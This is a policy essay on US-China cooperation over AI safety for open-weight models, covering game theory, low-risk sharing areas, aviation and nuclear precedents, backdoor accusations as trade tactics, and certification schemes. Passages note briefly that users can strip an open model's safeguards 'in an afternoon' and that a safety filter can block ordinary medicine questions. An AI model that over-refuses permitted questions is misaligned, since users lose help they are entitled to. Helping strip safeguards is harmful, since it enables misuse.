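Countries can sustain an exchange of short alerts more easily than an exchange of full reports. In general, d has to be at least the sender's loss divided by the receiver's gain. The sender loses little by sending a hash and one line about a fault. With a report that includes a working attack, the sender might lose 4 and the receiver gain only 3, and then no amount of patience would sustain the exchange.

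With common tests, neither country has a reason to leave once both have joined, because each gets 2 by staying and 0 by leaving. But if a country expects its rival to stay out, it should stay out too. Both joining and neither joining are therefore stable. A country should join if it thinks the chance that the other will join is more than one in three. Small visible steps, such as a trial with harmless questions, can help by making each country think the other is more likely to join.

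Other countries could do more than that. Suppose health ministries in Kenya and Brazil preferred models with published results on the common tests, so that a country joining alone gained 1 instead of losing 1. Each country would then do best by joining, whatever its rival did, so both staying out would no longer be a stable outcome. Competition for users would help safety cooperation, because each country would join to win customers.

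The games leave out the question of whose tests to adopt. If the tests suited American models, the United States might gain 3 and China only 1, and China would have reason to hold out for different ones. The games also treat each country as a single player, although companies usually have the information. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the risks best but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis.

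### What rivals can share at little risk

Many people in Washington worry more about helping Chinese developers build better models than about embarrassment. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rated four areas of safety work on this risk and three others.

| Area | Advances AI abilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals sensitive information | Gives a rival a chance to do harm |
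|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, including standards for incident reports | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared software and computers | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

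Protocols did best because they mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because testers learn how to get better performance from a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its scores on many tasks, and the developers of some reasoning models now build the instruction in. Tests of hacking or biology can also draw on knowledge that governments keep secret, although tests for false or biased content mostly avoid this problem.

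These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and they cover only the risks of cooperation. Cooperation on some topics may be low-risk because it achieves little. For example, two governments could agree on a definition of an AI incident and never send each other a report. Bucknall and colleagues also don't rate open models separately. Jointly testing an open model gives away less than testing a closed one, because the rival already has the model.

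RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly favors cooperation on risk-management protocols and incident reporting over technical help. One reason is that many safety methods have other uses. Training a model on human ratings can make it follow Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. Someone could use a hacking test to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help companies short of chips.

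RAND also warned that making AI safer can encourage riskier uses of it. A more reliable Chinese model might end up in weapons or power stations that would otherwise have gone without AI. But RAND thought the United States could learn from China on incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) proposes that the two countries share more than RAND recommends. They would discuss how to test for dangerous abilities, but not the test results. Experts could compare ways to organize a team that attacks a model's safeguards, or ways to use harmless laboratory experiments in place of dangerous ones. They could also discuss external filters, but not safeguards that require access to a model's inner workings. That restriction makes sense for closed models but protects very little in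 an open one.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests a rule of thumb for borderline cases, which is that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure either figure that precisely, but some cases are clear enough. For example, removing weapons-related biology from the training data makes a model less useful to a terrorist and gives it no new abilities.

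RAND argues that even a few months' lead from preventing leaks could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up, though it accepts that there is some truth in the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. The possible lead is a fair reason to withhold elicitation methods, but a poor one to withhold a report about a fault in an open model, because rivals can already download and study the model.

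### Boeing and Airbus

Aviation is a popular example of companies that compete for customers but cooperate on safety. In 1996, two airliners crashed after taking off from American cities, killing 340 people. According to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews 2007), a White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. Manufacturers and airlines had started their own safety group and soon brought in Airbus, according to TR News, a transportation research magazine.

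In 1997 the FAA and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Boeing and Airbus are both on its membership list, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*. The team decided early that airlines would not compete on safety, according to Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*.

Airlines send the FAA and its partners data about problems in flight, and analysts combine the data to find patterns. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a case in which the alarms that warn pilots when they fly too close to the ground sometimes sounded when pilots saw no danger, and pilots were becoming desensitized to them. The analysts worked out what triggered the unnecessary alarms and recommended two improvements, after which pilots reported fewer of them. Similarly, an AI model's safety filter could block so many ordinary questions about medicines that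 pharmacies turn it off. A single pharmacy might blame its own settings, but reports from fifty would show that the filter needed fixing.

The risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. The FAA credits the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other measures, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from sharing data.

Aircraft manufacturers also publish accident statistics that cover more than their own planes. Airbus's *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents* (2026) includes Boeing's jets. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*, published annually since 1969, uses an accident classification that the industry shares. AI developers could adopt a shared classification fairly easily. If American and Chinese testers used the same dozen categories for incidents with open models,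 outsiders could at least add up their figures.

Several conditions made this cooperation work. People who reported honest mistakes usually weren't punished, but the FAA could still close an airline that flouted the rules. A company can't sell an airliner without official approval. A crash can also hurt every airline by frightening passengers away from flying altogether.

Even then, companies sometimes concealed dangers. Boeing withheld information from regulators about a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people (Center for AI Policy, *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives*, 2024). A voluntary reporting system needs someone who can inspect the product independently.

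Open models allow for that inspection, but no regulator can stop every copy of a model from being used. With the 737 MAX, regulators' next step was to ground the plane. China was the first country to do so, in March 2019, two days before the United States, and together regulators soon stopped almost every 737 MAX from flying.

The aftermath also shows that safety and trade can be hard to separate. Chinese airlines didn't resume commercial flights with the plane until January 2023, about two years after American ones. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether China was being cautious or using the delay as leverage in its disputes with Washington. Boeing and Airbus had an easier relationship to manage because their home governments are allies.

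### Nuclear locks and laboratory visits

Even enemies have cooperated on nuclear weapons safety. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from detonating unless somebody enters the right code. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this worked because both sides clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. The Americans also didn't need to check whether the Soviets were sincere, since no government wants a rogue officer to be able to start a nuclear war.

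RAND adds that American and Soviet experts had already been in contact. The lack of such contact with China and Pakistan made it harder to share the locks with them, even though circumstances otherwise favored sharing. American officials also feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at a higher state of readiness.

The comparison between nuclear locks and safeguards on open models fails because a government that controls the lock on its own warhead wants it to hold, while a criminal who downloads a model wants its safeguards gone and can usually train them away. The closest equivalent to the nuclear lock is therefore something the developer does before releasing the weights, such as filtering the training data. The filtering method in *Deep Ignorance* is already public, so a developer in Beijing could adopt it without any agreement between governments.

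Castro's example is the cooperation between American and Soviet nuclear laboratories, which he places in the Cold War. One important part of it did happen then. In August 1988 Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure the force of an American nuclear test, and American scientists did the same at a Soviet site, to check methods for telling whether a test had stayed within a treaty limit of 150 kilotons. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, according to *Doomed to Cooperate* (Phippen, 2020), an interview with Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time.

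Most of the work on securing nuclear materials came later, after the Soviet Union collapsed and Washington feared that weapons or scientists might end up in other countries. In 1992 the directors of the weapons laboratories visited each other's sites and drew up a list of joint projects. Officials in Washington rejected most of it, while Moscow feared that the Americans would learn too much. Progress became easier by 1994. *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016) describes how the two sides looked for weak points together and improved security across the Russian nuclear complex. The Russian navy eventually let American specialists into warhead storage sites, on condition that they tell nobody outside their program.

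Hecker (2023) reports in *Epilogue* that no nuclear weapons were stolen and very little nuclear material went missing. He helped start the exchanges, so he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can know how much would have gone missing without them. Even so, the result is impressive for a country whose economy was collapsing.

That collapse is also the main reason to be careful with the comparison. In the 1990s Russia was poor, both governments feared the same thieves, and the two countries were no longer competing in the same way. China today is a strong competitor and isn't asking for help. The cooperation also depended on good relations. In 2014, after Russia moved into Ukraine, the United States cut off work with Russia on nuclear energy, and Russia ended cooperation on nuclear security.

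The 1988 experiment is a closer match for open models, because both sides measured the same explosion with their own instruments. Laboratories in Washington and Beijing could do this with a set of weights much more cheaply, and without letting anybody into a secret site. They would have to compare their methods first, though, because a model's score, unlike an explosion's yield, depends on how they test it. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, want America's national laboratories to play a key part in informal talks with China that include technical experts. They work for Sandia, one of those laboratories, but Sandia does have relevant experience.

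People looking for a model to copy naturally remember the successes, so anyone who argues from these precedents should also count the failures. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) studied three attempts at nuclear cooperation between great powers. The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each country let the other's planes photograph its territory. A halt to nuclear tests lasted only from 1958 to 1961. The third attempt, which concerned NATO's arrangements for sharing nuclear weapons, succeeded and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three cases are too few to give a success rate.

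### Trade weapons, free riders and sincerity

Loke and Casper acknowledge that either government could be tempted to write a safety test that its rival's models were likely to fail. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from telecommunications. Under world trade rules, countries are supposed to use international standards to prevent favoritism, but Chinese companies had pushed through some standards that suited them, which China could then impose on foreign companies. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception and think the most influential standards organizations still work well.

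In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models had to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that detailed safety standards were lacking. Meanwhile, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba told its employees to stop using the model, according to Xiao. Both governments may have been sincere, but outsiders can't easily tell a sincere safety warning from a trade tactic.

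Public weights protect against this only when the accused model is the open one. If the US government claims that Qwen has a backdoor, testers in Singapore can examine the weights for it. They can't do the same when the Chinese government makes a claim about Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. Publishing weights therefore makes it easier for others to support an accusation with evidence, and easier for the developer to refute a false one.

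Governments can best guard against misuse of standards by testing their own countries' models against the same threshold they use for foreign ones and publishing the results. The U.S. center publishes assessments only of Chinese models, which makes it harder to believe that it applies its standards evenly. Brookings also recommends against using safety talks to press China to give up open models. Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and Washington places no such limits on its own companies.

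A country can do safety work for its own benefit, even if others free-ride. Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each country tests models and reduces risks to protect its own people, whatever the other does, and the two exchange some of what they learn. Binding agreements would help but are not necessary. The argument is convincing for much of the work on open models. If CAISI finds a dangerous flaw in Qwen, American hospitals that use it benefit even if China does nothing.

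The argument is less convincing when one country bears the cost and others get most of the benefit. Suppose filtering the training data would cost a Chinese developer $3 million and prevent $20 million of harm worldwide, $2 million of it in China. A Chinese government that considered only its own interest wouldn't require the filtering, although the world as a whole would be $17 million better off. Somebody would have to offer China something in return, or foreign customers would have to insist on filtered models.

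Some also doubt China's sincerity. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, describes China's plan for WAICO as a "parallel-institution play" intended to challenge the British and American safety institutes. That may well be part of the motive, but a government that wants influence can also want to know when a model is leaking patients' records.

Sheehan argues that talks don't have to depend on trust. If Chinese officials say they test for a certain risk, American experts can ask how, and can often tell from the answer whether anyone has thought hard about it. He admits that this doesn't guarantee action. He also thinks the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for chips, because a government that makes a half-hearted concession won't keep working on a problem that keeps changing.

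China's safety record in other fields is better than skeptics might expect. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that it has achieved a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, according to Schmidt Sciences. Knight and Singer point to gene editing. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, China punished him and later outlawed unauthorized editing of this kind. This brought many of its rules into line with those in Europe and North America, "at least on paper".

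But a plane crash or reactor accident in China mostly hurts people in China, so these examples show that the government takes care when its own citizens are in danger. They are weaker evidence that it would take similar care over a model that a gang uses against hospitals abroad.

### One certificate for every model

The most ambitious proposal would require every model to pass the same safety tests, wherever it came from. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, argues that the alternative is protectionism. The United States could try to organize a worldwide boycott of Chinese models, as it did with Huawei's telecom equipment. He doubts this would work, because the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, and other countries now know they could suddenly lose access to American models.

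Under his plan, a neutral technical organization would set standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorized auditors would test models before release and certify those that passed. For open models, the United States would require distributors, including cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, to check that a foreign model had passed before hosting it. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one. He would begin more modestly, with the two governments exchanging information about risks and tests.

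Certification would give buyers a result they could compare across countries, which no government provides now. It would also give developers a clear target. But the plan's enforcement section refers to foreign models passing American certifications, and Beijing is unlikely to regard that as neutral. Hugging Face would have to require the same certificate for Nemotron and Qwen, on the same day and from the same auditors.

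A harder question is whether auditors should test a model with its safeguards or without them. A model tested as released could pass because of safeguards that users can remove in an afternoon. If auditors remove the safeguards first, a model can pass only if it lacks dangerous abilities. GLM-5.3 might then fail because of its hacking skills, as might any American open model that was equally good at hacking. The certificate would in effect limit how capable an open model could be. That may be the right policy for some abilities, but Beijing would see it as the kind of pressure that MacCarthy, in an article he co-wrote for Brookings the same day, wanted to keep out of the talks.

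The rule would work best on companies that want to obey the law, including most hospitals and banks. Like delisting, it wouldn't stop determined users.

Small developers could suffer most if every derivative model needed a certificate. If each certificate cost $5,000, certifying Qwen's more than 100,000 derivatives alone would cost over $500 million, and most hobbyists and many small firms would give up. Large companies with closed models could easily absorb the cost, so they would gain from a rule that drove small competitors away.

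One remedy is to certify only original models above a certain level of ability. The firm in Nairobi would then build on a certified model and pay nothing for certification. But the original certificate wouldn't show whether the firm's fine-tuning had weakened the safeguards.

A short automatic check could cover much of that gap. The host in Frankfurt could ask each new derivative 200 questions, some it should refuse and some it should answer. Running the model would cost about 24 cents, assuming about 1,000 tokens per question and $1.20 per million tokens, the price of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Grading the answers would cost more, but the host could warn the firm before the first customer asked about blood thinners.
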